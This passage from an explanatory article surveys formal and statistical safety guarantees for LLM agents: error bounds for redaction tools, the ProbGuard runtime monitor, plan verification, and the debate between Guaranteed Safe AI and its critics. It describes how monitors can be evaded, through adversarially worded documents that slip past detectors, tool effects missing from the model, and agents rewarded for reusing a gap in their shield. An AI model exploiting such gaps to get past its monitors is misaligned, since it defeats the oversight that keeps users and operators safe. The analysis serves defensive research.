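A tool's error rate can be estimated from tests. If a redaction tool makes no mistakes in 300 independent tests, its error rate is below about 1%, at 95% confidence. An agent that sends 20 redacted files could then have up to a 20% chance of leaking something. A company that accepts at most a 5% chance of a leak would have to stop the agent after five files.

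The bound also assumes that attackers can't influence the tools' failures, which Solko-Breslin and colleagues leave for others to validate. An attacker who writes a document for the agent to read might word it so that the detector misses the sensitive part. The detector could then fail on almost all such documents, even if it failed on only 1% of the test documents. The monitor also needs a complete description of each tool's effects. If a tool saves an extra copy in a public folder and the description omits this, the model lacks that transition.

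*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) learns the transitions from recorded runs instead. Experts choose a few true-or-false facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the agent is in the kitchen, and define which combinations are unsafe. The program counts how often one combination follows another, builds a Markov chain from these counts and uses a model checker to compute the probability of staying safe. If this probability falls below a threshold, the program warns the agent or stops it.

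In tests with a household agent based on GPT-4o-mini, warnings reduced unsafe behaviour by 65% and preserved 80% of task completion. The strictest version, which stops the agent, reduced unsafe behaviour by 94%, but the agent completed fewer tasks. The warning is only text added to the prompt, so unlike a shield, it doesn't prevent the agent from taking the unsafe action.

Wang and colleagues also tested the monitor on a simulated self-driving system that doesn't use a language model. The monitor raised an alarm before the violation in all seven scenarios. At the setting without false alarms, the average warning time ranged from 0.01 to 15.84 seconds. The shortest average is less than the roughly 0.1 seconds the monitor needs for its calculation.

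They prove that, with enough data, the computed probability of staying safe is close to the true one. For the driving model, even at the lower end of the sensitivity they report, keeping the error to at most 5% with 95% confidence would take more than 10¹⁶ visits to each state. They switch to a weaker guarantee that needs fewer samples, but the 30 runs they recorded per scenario are still too few for formal certification.

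Another assumption, which more data would not remove, is that the agent's behaviour is a Markov chain over the chosen facts. Whether a household agent leaves the kitchen with the stove on may depend on a request it received ten minutes earlier. If no fact in the model records that request, the chain averages over cases where the agent is about to leave and cases where it is not.

Other methods check an agent's plan before the agent acts. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, describes systems that translate a plan from ordinary language into a finite graph, translate the requirements into temporal logic, and run a model checker. The proof covers the graph, but it may not apply to the plan if the translation contains an error. The survey also describes a design that places the language model inside a finite-state machine and lets it choose any available option. A proof for this design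 can hold for every output of the language model if the surrounding software enforces the machine's rules. Some systems use a language model as the verifier, which gives no such assurance because a model that produces an unsafe plan can also generate a justification for it.

### The case for proof-based AI safety and its critics

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a similar approach for AI systems in general, including very capable ones. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects the world, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier provides a proof that people can audit. For the corridor robot, these are the POMDP, the sets REACH and AVOID, and the model checker. Sanjit Seshia, a co-author, also helped develop the shortcut method for winning regions.

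The arguments for controller synthesis also apply when the policy or the perception is a neural network. Tests cannot rule out a rare catastrophe, and an AI system may behave differently in situations that the tests didn't include. People can also check a proposed controller without trusting the AI system that found it.

Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) objects that proofs are about symbols, not the physical world. The harms people fear most from advanced AI involve biology and human behaviour. Nobody can model these precisely enough or measure their starting state in enough detail.

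A world model doesn't have to be precise for the avoidance guarantee to hold. It can allow for more than could really happen, as an over-approximating POMDP does. But the extra possibilities can leave no winning support, as they did for the taxiing aircraft, which has only 15 safe states. Similarly, a model in which people might do anything after reading a message would rule out sending any message.

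Supporters can also limit the claim to particular tasks and interfaces. This works best where engineers have built the environment. A file system stores its permissions exactly, so a monitor can enforce a rule about them without interpreting text. Checking whether a permitted file contains the design of a dangerous molecule requires a classifier, and the guarantee then depends on the classifier's error rate. Dickson's objection is therefore much stronger against a general promise of safe AI than against guarantees about access to files, tools and networks.

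Supporters can add that every safety argument relies on assumptions, and that a formal model at least makes them explicit so others can examine them. Critics can answer that a proof may give people too much confidence in a wrong model. Learning makes this worse, because a robot that moves at random may rarely find a gap in its shield, while an agent rewarded for using the gap will learn to return to it. The avoidance theorem treats the agent as an opponent, so it covers everything the agent can do within the model, but it doesn't help with a gap that the model leaves out.
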